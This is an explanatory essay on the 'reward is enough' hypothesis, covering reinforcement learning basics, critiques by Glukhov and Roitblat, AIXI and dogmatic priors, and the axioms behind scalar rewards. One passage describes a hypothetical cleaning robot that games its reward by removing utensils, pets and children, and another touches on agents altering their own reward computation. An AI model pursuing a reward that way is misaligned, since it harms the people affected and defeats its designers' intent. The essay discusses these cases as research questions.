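# Whether Reward Maximization Alone Can Produce General Intelligence

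## How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. Engineers have used it to build programs that play board games, steer robots and, more recently, work through mathematical problems in words. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence, with all its abilities, can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "reward" and "maximize" mean, and on what else the system learns from.

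### Agent, environment and reward

RL divides the world into two parts. The agent is the part that chooses actions, and the environment is everything else. At each time step t the agent receives an observation O_t and puts out an action A_t. The environment responds with the next observation and with a reward, a single number meant to measure progress towards a goal. Silver and colleagues write the agent as a function of its whole history:

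A_t = α(H_t), where H_t = O_1, A_1, …, O_(t−1), A_(t−1), O_t

The agent is any rule that turns the history of everything that has happened so far into the next action. The definition allows α to be a lookup table, a neural network or a squirrel's brain, but it must fit into finite machinery and run in real time. If an agent takes too long to decide whether to flee from a lion, the effect is the same as choosing to stand still. Textbooks usually replace the history with a state, S_t, a summary of everything about the past that affects the future.

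In reinforcement learning, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment, according to the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). By this rule, the environment includes a robot's motors, joints and cameras, an animal's muscles and skeleton, and any other agents nearby. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge (a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it). The computation of the reward also lies outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside the robot's casing. This is a convention for stating the problem, so engineers building an actual machine have to ensure that the agent cannot arbitrarily change how its reward is computed.

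Rewards are often simple in practice. A robot learning to leave a maze might get −1 for every step it spends inside. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, got 0 until the end of a Go game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Sutton and Barto warn against using rewards to teach an agent how to reach its goal. If a chess program is rewarded for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

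### Return and discounting

The agent's aim is to maximize the return, the total of its future rewards, and not the next reward alone. When the interaction has no natural end this total can be infinite, so the usual definition shrinks each reward according to how far off it is:

G_t = R_(t+1) + γR_(t+2) + γ²R_(t+3) + … = Σ γ^k R_(t+k+1)

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, the agent gives more weight to later rewards.

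An agent at a fork in a corridor can turn left or right. Turning left gives a reward of 1 on the next step and ends the episode. Turning right gives nothing for five steps and then 10 on the sixth. The return for turning left is 1 whatever the discount factor γ is, while the return for turning right is γ⁵ × 10. Right is better at γ = 0.9, where its return is about 5.9, but left is better at γ = 0.5, where the return for turning right is only about 0.31. The two choices tie at γ ≈ 0.63. At γ = 0.9, the reward of 10 is still the better choice if it arrives up to 21 steps later than the reward of 1, and at γ = 0.99 the limit is 229 steps.

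Two agents in the same corridor with the same rewards can thus have different best behaviour. The instruction "maximize reward" is incomplete until someone specifies how to combine the rewards. Besides discounting, Silver and colleagues allow a plain sum over a finite number of steps or the average reward per step.

### Policies, values and learning from predictions

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action from what it has observed, often by giving each possible action a probability. A value function estimates the return that will follow from a situation, or from an action in a situation, if the agent follows a given policy. In the right-hand corridor, with γ = 0.9, the last cell before the reward has a value of 10. Counting back toward the fork, the other cells have values of 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56, and turning right at the fork has a value of 5.9. Only the last cell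 yields a reward, but these values let the agent choose well at the fork without waiting for the outcome.

The agent has to learn these numbers, and one way is to wait for the end of the episode and compare each estimate with the return that actually followed. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. It compares each prediction with the next one. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Five minutes later, on reaching the car, the driver sees rain and expects another 35 minutes. The new total is 40, so the first estimate looks 10 minutes too low, and the driver can correct it right there in the car park. In symbols, the simplest version is:

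new V(S_t) = V(S_t) + step × [R_(t+1) + γV(S_(t+1)) − V(S_t)]

V is the estimated value, and "step" is a small fraction that sets the size of each correction. The term in square brackets is the TD error. In the driving example, the minutes on each leg serve as rewards, and γ is 1. Although the method updates one guess using another, mathematicians have proved that, for a fixed policy, it converges to the correct values if they are stored in a table and the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

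Learning this way can be slow. Suppose all estimates at the fork start at zero. On the agent's first trip down the right-hand corridor, only the last cell's estimate changes, because the reward arrives only there. On the second trip the cell before it changes, and so on back to the fork, where the estimate for turning right first changes on the sixth trip. Methods that look several steps ahead need fewer trips.

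### Exploration

The agent at the fork may never make six trips. If it turns left first, it gets a reward of 1, and its estimate for left rises above its estimate for right. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will then turn left forever. It needs to explore, which means trying actions that currently look worse to find out whether they are. A common rule is to take the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action the rest of the time. If the agent picks at random on one visit in ten, it turns right on one visit in twenty, and on average it needs 120 visits before its estimate for right changes.

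Sutton and Barto measured how much reward a learner loses by not exploring, using 2,000 randomly generated problems. Each problem had ten actions with unknown average rewards, and each learner made 1,000 choices. The learner that never explored ended up with an average reward of about 1 per choice, compared with a best possible average of about 1.55. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first samples of that action gave disappointing rewards and it never tried the action again. A learner that chose at random a tenth of the time usually found the best action, but it could never take it more than 91% of the time because it kept choosing at random even after finding it.

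### Acting with and without a world model

The methods described so far are model-free, meaning the agent learns what is good without learning what leads to what. A world model is a learned predictor of what will happen next, given the agent's actions. An agent with a world model can plan, meaning it can consider possible futures before experiencing them. At the fork, it could remember a single trip to the right, repeat the value updates over the remembered steps as often as needed, and bring the 10 back to the fork without walking the corridor again.

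Replaying remembered steps can reduce the number of episodes an agent needs to learn a task, as Sutton and Barto showed in a maze of 47 cells. Their agents used the same learning rule and differed only in how many remembered steps they replayed for each real one. The agent that replayed none took about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance. The agent that replayed five steps took about five episodes, and the one that replayed fifty took three.

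Planning with a wrong model can keep an agent from finding a better route. In another maze, the experimenters opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps, and the planning agent never found it. Its model contained no shortcut, so the more it planned, the less likely it was to explore and find one. A modified agent found the shortcut because its planning included a small bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time. This bonus was separate from the environment's reward, and the designers added it so that the agent would get more of that reward in the end.

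### Reward, imitation and prediction

Most machine learning does not use reward. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce recorded behaviour, usually that of humans. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, adjusts the learner until it chooses the same actions as a teacher did in the recorded situations. Predictive learning trains a system to predict the next observation, which then serves as the right answer, so no teacher is needed.

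| Learning from | Data | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The agent's own actions and the rewards that followed | Raises the return, often by reducing errors in predicted return |
| Imitation | Recorded situations, each with the teacher's action | Reduces the mismatch with the teacher's actions |
| Prediction | Sequences of observations | Reduces the gap between the expected and the actual next observation |

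Sutton and Barto call the feedback in imitation instructive because it gives the correct action regardless of what the learner did. Reward is evaluative, which means it scores the action the learner took but does not show whether another action would have scored higher. This is why exploration is a problem in RL and hardly arises in imitation.

Suppose someone films a hundred people at the fork and ninety of them turn left. A system that imitates them will turn left about nine times in ten. A system that learns to predict will know what lies down each corridor, but that knowledge alone gives it no reason to prefer either. An agent learning from reward with γ = 0.9 can learn to turn right every time, but it has to walk the corridors itself. Silver and colleagues argue more generally that prediction supplies no principle for selecting actions, and that imitation may not reach beyond what people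 in the data already do. McGill University lecture slides on *Reward is Enough* add the argument that the world may be too complex to model in full without goals to direct the modelling.

The argument about prediction holds only when the data are observations of the world at large. When the data are records of what people did, as human text is, predicting the next item amounts to imitating the person, and running the predictor forward produces a policy.

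### How language models combine them

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of mostly human-written text. Anthropic says the training data for its *Claude Fable 5* includes publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of one. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. Pretraining involves no reward, and the model's output doesn't affect the text it is trained on next.

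Engineers apply RL to a language model after pretraining it. The prompt is the observation, the tokens the model writes are its actions, and the reward usually arrives when the answer is complete. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests, or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. In one common recipe, the model tries the same problem several times and training compares the attempts. If two of eight attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, the average reward is 0.25. The correct attempts are then 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the others less probable. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

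A network with random settings would practically never write a correct proof by accident, so it would have almost no reward to learn from. Pretraining provides a policy that already succeeds some of the time, which is much of the reason it comes before reinforcement learning.

### Two senses of "reward alone"

The claim that reward alone could produce intelligence can mean either that reward is the sole objective, so everything the agent learns serves it, or that reward is the sole learning signal, so nothing else drives the learning. People on both sides of the dispute switch between these two meanings.

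Reward is the only goal of the maze agent that replays remembered steps, but it is not the agent's only learning signal. The agent also learns which cell led to which, and would keep learning this in a stretch of maze with no reward. Reward is close to the sole learning signal in evolutionary search, which tries out whole policies, keeps those that score best and varies them at random. Sutton and Barto point out that such a method discards much of the available information. If a policy wins a game, all its choices get credit, including those for positions that never came up.

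Silver and colleagues defend the first reading. They answer the objection that reward provides too little information to learn from in a complex world by arguing that an effective agent may also use other signals in its experience, such as predictions of observations, the behaviour of other agents, and value estimates, which turn a rare reward into frequent corrections. The objection therefore counts against the second reading but leaves their hypothesis largely unaffected. Nor does their hypothesis support the idea of building an agent that learns only from reward.

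Language models are harder to classify. Reward is clearly not their only learning signal. Whether it is their only objective depends on how one counts pretraining, which reduces prediction error before any reward exists. Silver and colleagues allow designers to give an agent knowledge at the start, much as evolution gives a newborn gazelle the ability to run, and pretraining could count as a way of doing this. But if any training that later proves useful for reward counts as serving reward, almost every system would have reward as its only objective. It seems more sensible to treat the pretrained model as the starting point and credit reward only with what the model gains once RL begins.

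## What the reward-is-enough hypothesis claims

Silver and colleagues propose that intelligence and everything that goes with it "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". This hypothesis is more careful than the paper's title. It offers an explanation of why squirrels, people and perhaps future machines have the abilities they have, but no method for building any of them. Sutton made the same distinction a few months later in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a recorded conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. When Hanson asked why the paper had so little about how an agent builds models of the world, Sutton replied, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

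### Three neighbouring claims

The reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. It doesn't imply anything about what abilities an agent gains by pursuing a goal. Reward-is-enough could be true even if some human purpose, such as keeping a promise whatever the consequences, couldn't be faithfully expressed as a number. It only needs to be true that maximizing some ordinary rewards, such as food, requires intelligence. Sutton accepts both claims, but others in the field are warier of the reward hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the field's dogmas and argues for a more nuanced view of it.

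The hypothesis holds that abilities arise implicitly from maximizing rewards that do not specify them. Silver and colleagues call this "much stronger" than the trivial claim, which they accept, that a designer can induce almost any behaviour by rewarding it. For example, a robot that maximizes a reward for naming objects correctly will recognize objects, but only because the designer chose object recognition as the goal.

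Finally, Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in complex environments will in practice become generally intelligent. If correct, they say, this offers a complete pathway to artificial general intelligence. The conjecture could fail even if the hypothesis holds. For example, a mathematician's talent may ultimately serve reward, but perhaps no learner anyone can build would acquire it from reward in the time available.

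### The argument

Silver and colleagues do not number their premises, but the argument comes to something like this:

1. In a rich enough environment, an agent cannot get high reward without many of the abilities we associate with intelligence.
2. An agent that maximizes reward gets high reward wherever high reward is possible.
3. So, in a rich enough environment, a reward maximizer has those abilities.

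The conclusion follows from the premises, and the premise about maximizers is nearly true by definition. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the premise about rich environments, which "Reward Is Enough" supports mainly with examples.

One example in "Reward Is Enough" is a squirrel whose reward is relief from hunger. To keep hunger down, it has to recognize good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff about them so that other squirrels don't steal the nuts. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and some social intelligence all serve one goal. The paper argues that this goal explains more than studying each ability alone would. A theory of vision can describe how an animal tells crocodiles from logs, while the reward explains why it needs to.

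The second example is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, perhaps as judged by a person who checks occasionally. *Reward is enough* says that the robot needs perception to tell clean plates from dirty ones, language to predict future mess from conversation, and social intelligence to get young children to make less mess, and that behaviour that maximizes cleanliness "must therefore yield all these abilities". Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, disagrees, because the robot could also maximize cleanliness by permanently getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. A human has to supply the constraints that rule this out, so in Glukhov's view the argument tacitly relies on human intelligence.

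This is a serious argument about safety, but it seems to prove less about intelligence than Glukhov wants. A robot that forced a family out of their own kitchen would need plenty of perception and planning, and probably some social skill. The objection does weaken the word "all" in the hypothesis. The reward doesn't determine which abilities appear, because there may be an unforeseen route to high reward that requires a different set.

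The pebble collector is the oddest of the three examples and the most important to the argument. It gets a reward of +1 for every round pebble it collects. "Reward Is Enough" suggests that to do this very well, the agent may need to classify pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent pebble-collecting technology or build a corporation. The example is meant to show that intelligence doesn't require a cleverly designed reward, because even a trivial one is enough if the world is complicated enough.

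Whether maximizing reward requires intelligence depends on the reward as well as the complexity of the world. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe an environment with intricate structure in which the reward is always at its maximum, whatever the agent does, so doing nothing is an optimal policy. The reward must be hard to get, and a more intelligent agent must be able to get more of it. A reward for collecting pebbles meets these conditions better than a reward for reducing hunger, because a squirrel that is full cannot gain more reward by eating.

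The behavior that maximizes reward also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the pebble collector can pick up 100 pebbles a day on the beach forever, or spend 1,000 days building a quarry that then yields 10,000 a day. With a discount rate of 0.99 per day, the beach is worth 10,000 pebbles and the quarry about 43, so the agent does better to stay on the beach. With 0.999, the beach is worth 100,000 and the quarry about 3.7 million, so it does better to build the quarry, even though the reward and the world are the same. Silver and colleagues may be right in claiming that intelligence is robust to the choice of reward, but their pebble example needs a farsighted agent.

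The hypothesis also needs an agent that is extremely good at maximizing reward. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles can get a decent number by walking the beach with a bucket, and it would need a corporation to collect them only somewhere near the maximum. Real agents fall short of the maximum, often by a lot, and we can't tell from the argument how much ability to expect from an agent that gets, say, a hundredth of the possible reward.

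### Social intelligence, language, imitation and generalization

The longest part of "Reward Is Enough" covers abilities that researchers usually define as separate problems. For each ability, the paper makes the problem part of a single agent's environment.

Game theorists often describe good social behaviour as a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Silver and colleagues instead consider one agent maximizing its reward in a world that contains other agents, and they argue that it can do better than an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy is to pick each option at random a third of the time, which breaks even on average against anybody. Against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. If the opponent catches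 on, the best reply changes, and the agent may have to randomize or conceal what it knows, so reward maximization would also explain bluffing.

"Reward Is Enough" (2021) acknowledges that predicting text has been very successful, but doubts that it is enough to produce the full range of language abilities. What people say often depends on what they can see and feel, as when two people carry an awkward object together. People also use language to get results, as a salesperson does, and the words they need depend on their situation, so a miner needs different words from a farmer. Some uses of language, such as working out how to talk about a new disease, may go beyond any existing body of text. The paper argues that reward creates pressure to learn language, because an agent that understands a shout of "danger" avoids harm and one that can negotiate for food eats better.

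This explains fairly well why a newcomer among speakers would benefit from learning to speak. It explains less well how the first speakers got started, or why language developed so far beyond warnings and requests. Glukhov supports this objection with the examples of literature, philosophy and religion, which can leave the people who produce them much worse off. The history of AI also counts against this part of the paper, because the systems that now use language best first learned it by predicting human text and were trained with reward afterwards.

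"Reward Is Enough" speculates that an agent could also learn to imitate because doing so increases its reward, treating other people as one more part of the world worth observing. Behavioural cloning needs a record of the demonstrator's actions, which a baby watching its mother doesn't have. The baby has to work out how her body corresponds to its own, often with her hands out of view, and some of the people around it set bad examples. People can even copy something that isn't an agent, as when someone sees a log that has fallen across a stream and gets the idea of a bridge.

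"Reward Is Enough" treats generalization as something that happens within a single, unending task, whereas the term usually means carrying a solution from one task to another, such as from photographs to paintings. For example, a fruit-eating animal comes to a new tree every day and may at some point be injured or face a drought, with no signal that a new task has begun. The paper likewise defines general intelligence as what an agent needs in order to pursue a single reward through a single, sufficiently varied life.

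### What the authors concede

Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about sample efficiency, meaning how much experience an agent needs before it behaves well. They say the speed of learning depends on the environment, the algorithm and the assumptions built into it, and that one can construct environments where learning fails. They also say an agent with a long life cannot learn unless it gets feedback along the way.

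"Reward Is Enough" allows for innate knowledge, such as a newborn gazelle's, but predicts that agents with longer and richer lives will rely more on learning, because no designer could foresee everything. Reward is the agent's only objective, but the agent may also learn from other signals. Whether it needs them depends on how much information reward carries.

The slides from McGill, where one of the paper's authors is based, make more modest claims. They call the paper a thought experiment, suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title, and describe most environments used in reinforcement learning research as definitely not rich enough.

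The hypothesis allows the agent to start with knowledge, learn from anything it observes, use algorithms that nobody has discovered yet and take as long as it needs. Even so, it would be wrong about any important part of intelligence that never helped any agent get more of any plausible reward. It also implies that researchers should stop writing a separate objective for each ability and let one objective organize them all, which could turn out to be bad advice.

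The claim about rich environments is also substantive, but plants and bacteria are a problem for it because they live in the same natural world as people. Glukhov points out that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, with bacteria a distant second. If reproductive success is the reward, they have done very well without language or planning. A defender of the hypothesis could correctly reply that an organism's body is part of its environment, so a plant faces a different problem from an ape. But then a "rich environment" has to include a body that can use intelligence and circumstances in which simpler solutions don't work, and the natural world doesn't guarantee either.

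### Is the argument circular?

Roitblat (2021), in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, reduces the paper to three propositions: maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures success in achieving goals. Together, they define intelligence as the ability to get reward while also claiming that maximizing reward produces it. Roitblat compares this to the doctor in Molière's play who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

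Sutton told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximize reward is intelligent "almost by definition", which comes close to conceding Roitblat's point. Roitblat would be right if that were the whole hypothesis.

But this circularity affects only the word "intelligence." The paper also makes claims about particular abilities, which people can recognize without knowing anything about reward. For example, anyone can test whether a robot can tell a clean plate from a dirty one. A player who keeps winning at chess is good at chess by definition, but someone had to discover that winning consistently requires protecting the king. Similarly, the claim that high reward in a given environment requires language could be false.

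Roitblat's charge of confirmation bias is harder to answer. Roitblat argues that Silver and colleagues present cases that fit their hypothesis without considering other explanations. The paper does compare reward with rival objectives, including prediction, imitation and evolution, but it doesn't address the possibility that an ability is a by-product. Roitblat borrows an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. Putting a dome on arches creates roughly triangular spaces between the arches, called spandrels. The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice are so beautifully decorated that the building might seem to have been designed around them. Some human abilities may also be by-products, and the phrase "can be understood as subserving" reward is loose enough to cover them after the fact. A real test would be to change the reward or the environment and check whether the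 ability disappears.

"Reward is enough" presents AlphaZero, its main example of success, as a program that learned everything about Go from wins and losses. Roitblat lists what the designers gave it: the rules, turn-taking, the board as input, a probability for each legal move as output, self-play, and a method for searching the tree of possible moves. Silver and colleagues could answer that they allow for innate knowledge, but the designers had still done much of the work of turning Go into a problem that reward could solve.

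### Behaviourism and economic man

Behaviourism was a school of psychology that explained what animals and people do by their history of stimuli and rewards, referring as little as possible to what goes on inside them. B. F. Skinner, its best-known member, extended it to language, and the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked Skinner's account in 1959. Chomsky observed that someone who looks at a painting may say "Dutch" but could equally have said "hideous" or something unrelated to the painting. The behaviourist has to assume a past reward for whatever the person said, but cannot show that it existed.

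Silver and colleagues address the comparison with behaviourism in one sentence, which says that reinforcement learning differs by letting the agent build and use an internal state. Glukhov replies that even Skinner never denied internal states, but thought them secondary to the history that produced them. If so, stimulus, response and reinforcement correspond closely to state, action and reward.

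In his conversation with Hanson, Sutton recalls that there was a big fight and behaviourism lost, though he says he hasn't studied the controversy carefully. He rejects the behaviourist label because people in his field spend their time on what happens inside the agent: value functions, policies and models. He doesn't mind the charge of reductionism. He says people have got used to the idea that they are made of atoms, and perhaps they are also very complicated reward maximizers in a very complicated world.

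Both sides seem to be right about different things. Reinforcement learning as a field studies how agents work internally, but the reward-is-enough hypothesis is neutral about this by design. In that respect, it is about as focused on external behavior as Skinner's behaviorism.

Hanson gives two examples of behavior that reward does not easily explain. Children go on saying "we go to the store" after their mothers correct them, so it is unclear what reward shapes their grammar. Rats that have learned to press a lever for food will largely ignore a bowl of free food and keep pressing. The much better of Sutton's two replies is the value function, an estimate of future reward. A chess player gets no reward until the game ends but has a sense throughout of doing better or worse, and can learn from each rise in that estimate. Sutton explains the pleasure Hanson describes in winning a grant as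 a jump in predicted reward. Temporal-difference learning expresses Skinner's idea of secondary reinforcement as an equation that can be tested.

The weaker reply is that we don't know what our rewards are, and that they probably include an intrinsic motivation to understand the world. That may well be true, but the hypothesis is substantive only if somebody specifies the reward before looking at the behaviour. If a theorist can add a reward for curiosity whenever food doesn't explain what an animal did, and then another for lever-pressing, the hypothesis reduces to the trivial claim that some reward fits any behaviour.

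Glukhov also sees in the paper a return of *Homo economicus*, the economists' imaginary person who always pursues the greatest gain. Real people often don't behave this way. The typical innovator can expect little or nothing, since most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Criminals often earn less over a lifetime than they would have in an ordinary job. People also stay committed to marriages and friendships when something better comes along.

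None of this refutes the hypothesis, because money needn't be the reward, and because an agent that learns from reward can be bad at getting it. Such an agent also doesn't have to calculate the payoff of each career beforehand, as Glukhov requires, since it can adjust as rewards come in. Sutton thinks apparent conflicts between goals, such as home and work, are choices between strategies for getting one underlying reward. He calls this single-number reward his "null hypothesis". Glukhov's point about experience is stronger. To learn by trial and error what founding a company is worth, a person would have to found many companies, and nobody lives long enough. This counts against the conjecture about learning, but not against the hypothesis itself.

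### Did evolution do the work?

The only known general intelligence is a product of evolution. Silver and colleagues account for this by treating reproductive success as one possible reward signal, and mutation and recombination as one way of maximizing it. On their view, evolution explains the brain a baby is born with, and trial-and-error learning during life helps explain how it becomes an adult's. Sutton adds that evolution shows how much complexity can come from a simple goal.

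Glukhov disputes the view that evolution maximizes a reward. Much genetic change is neutral, traits are lost as well as gained, and higher primates mostly have one or two young at a time, whereas their ancestors had litters. Natural selection removes what fails, but in Glukhov's account it doesn't maximize anything. If so, reproductive success is only loosely analogous to a reward, though the analogy may still be useful.

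Roitblat objects that reward only selects among alternatives, which something else has to produce. A mouse thrown into a cave won't learn to fly and find its way by sonar, however much it would gain from doing so. Genetic variation produces the alternatives in nature, and Roitblat argues that the programmer produces them in a machine.

This is correct for the most basic actions but less convincing for what an agent builds from them. A robot's designers supply the motor commands and a Go program's designers supply the legal moves, but nobody supplies the sequences. AlphaZero discovered openings that human players had not used. An agent that tries new combinations and keeps the successful ones both produces alternatives and selects among them. But the number of combinations is a problem, and evolution is not an encouraging precedent, because it had hundreds of millions of years and an enormous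 number of organisms running in parallel. If most of a human child's ability to learn comes from that search, no animal has done what the conjecture requires of a machine that starts with little and learns within one lifetime. The designers can make up the difference with innate knowledge, but the more they add, the less of the machine's intelligence can be attributed to reward.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

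Long before the 2021 paper, Legg and Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, had turned the link between reward and intelligence into mathematics. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

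The weights follow Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, which nobody considers a more intelligent answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them this way.

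The measure gives a low score to an agent that excels only in a complex environment. For example, if there are three environments with descriptions of 2, 3 and 10 bits, an agent that is perfect in the most complex one and useless in the others scores about 0.001, while an agent that gets 0.3 in each scores about 0.11. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, is less intelligent than a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions paid off.

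Under this definition, maximizing reward is trivially enough for intelligence, because intelligence is just expected reward. The formula doesn't include any particular ability. The definition also differs from the 2021 hypothesis in averaging over all environments, whereas Silver and colleagues imagine a single rich one.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in. It starts by giving every possible environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)), and after each observation it gives more weight to those that predicted what happened. Before each action, it considers all possible futures in all the remaining environments and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K in general, and even if K were known, the calculation would be far too large. But as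 a limit case it is very close to what the hypothesis describes: an agent with unlimited computing power in which everything serves reward.

For some years the theory looked good. Legg and Hutter reported a proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or strictly on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. They noticed this problem but expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided the machine was simple.

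Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of machine can matter as much as anything could, because it fixes AIXI's prior, its beliefs before it has seen anything. Their main construction, the "dogmatic prior", starts with any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and an environment they call hell. Hell behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then choose a machine on which hell has such a short program that AIXI starts out about 99% sure that it is in hell.

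Returns are scaled so that the best possible is 1. AIXI believes that if it departs from the policy, it has a 99% chance of getting nothing and will otherwise get at most 1, so its expected return from departing is at most about 0.01. It will therefore follow the policy for as long as it expects more than that from doing so. The normal environment and the threatening one look exactly alike to an agent that never departs from the policy, so AIXI stays 99% sure of the threat however much experience it gains, even as it learns to predict the results of its own behaviour correctly.

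A dogmatic AIXI can get stuck predicting only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. For some choices of machine, AIXI's universal intelligence as measured on another machine is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. For others, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, from taking any action.

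Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the odd machine be able to imitate an ordinary one with a short translation program doesn't exclude it, because that program needs only 7 bits in the example above.

Pure prediction doesn't have this problem. A predictor that starts with a strange prior makes a limited number of extra mistakes and then recovers, because it sees the right answer whatever it guessed. An agent sees only the results of its own actions. Leike and Hutter trace the failure to a lack of exploration, as with the learner at the fork that tries the left corridor once and never tries the right one. AIXI fails this way even though it has unlimited computing power and makes the best possible decision given its beliefs.

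Adding exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its confidence in that hypothesis, and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration can be dangerous. One agent that provably does well on average eventually has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet that standard of success by walking into a trap, because once trapped it may have few mistakes left to make. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard would be.

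This result affects how to read "maximizer" in the argument for reward-is-enough. AIXI maximizes the reward it expects, given its beliefs. Silver and colleagues mean an agent that actually gets the reward, so the result doesn't refute their hypothesis, more or less by definition. Their conjecture about learning is more vulnerable, because what an agent learns depends on what it believed at the start and what it was willing to try. Leike and Hutter note that the ideal Bayesian agent, given a horizon that keeps growing, does converge on the best behaviour in environments where it can always get back to where it was, so that no mistake is permanent. The gazelle's savannah doesn't meet this condition, because some mistakes there are permanent.

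## Whether a single number can express every goal

The maze robot, the pebble collector and AIXI all get their goals as a single number, or scalar. If some goals can't be expressed that way, nobody can give them to an agent built to maximize reward, however intelligent it becomes. According to the reward hypothesis, no such goals exist. In Sutton's wording, maximizing reward covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes".

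The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that anyone who accepts both this definition and Sutton's reward hypothesis should conclude that solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building AI. They list the conditions a goal has to meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than accepting or rejecting it outright.

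### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done. Because the world is partly random, the preferences must also cover lotteries over histories, such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another. The first four conditions are the axioms of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

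Completeness requires a person to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Someone who does not know how to compare a gain in justice with a gain in mercy violates this axiom. This differs from indifference because adding a small bonus to one option would make an indifferent person prefer it, but might not do so for someone who does not know how to compare the two.

Transitivity rules out cycles, but three owners of a household robot can create one by voting on its chores. Suppose the first owner ranks cooking above cleaning above gardening, the second ranks cleaning above gardening above cooking, and the third ranks gardening above cooking above cleaning. Then a majority prefers cooking to cleaning, cleaning to gardening, and gardening to cooking.

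Independence requires that if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it when a coin toss might replace either with the same third option. Goals that limit an average can violate this. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as it can while damaging at most one parcel a day on average. Driving carefully, it makes 5 deliveries a day and damages nothing. Driving fast, it makes 10 but damages 2 parcels, which is over the limit, so careful driving is better. If the owner instead tosses a coin each morning and leaves the robot in the garage on heads, careful driving averages 2.5 deliveries a day. Fast driving averages 5 deliveries and one damaged parcel, which is within the limit, so fast driving is now better.

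The continuity axiom rules out absolute priorities. It requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. If a taxi must never accept any added risk of killing someone to save time, its goal violates this axiom, because saving a minute cannot justify even the smallest added risk of death. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops this axiom and arrives at lexicographic rewards, which are lists of numbers in which the second matters only when the first is tied.

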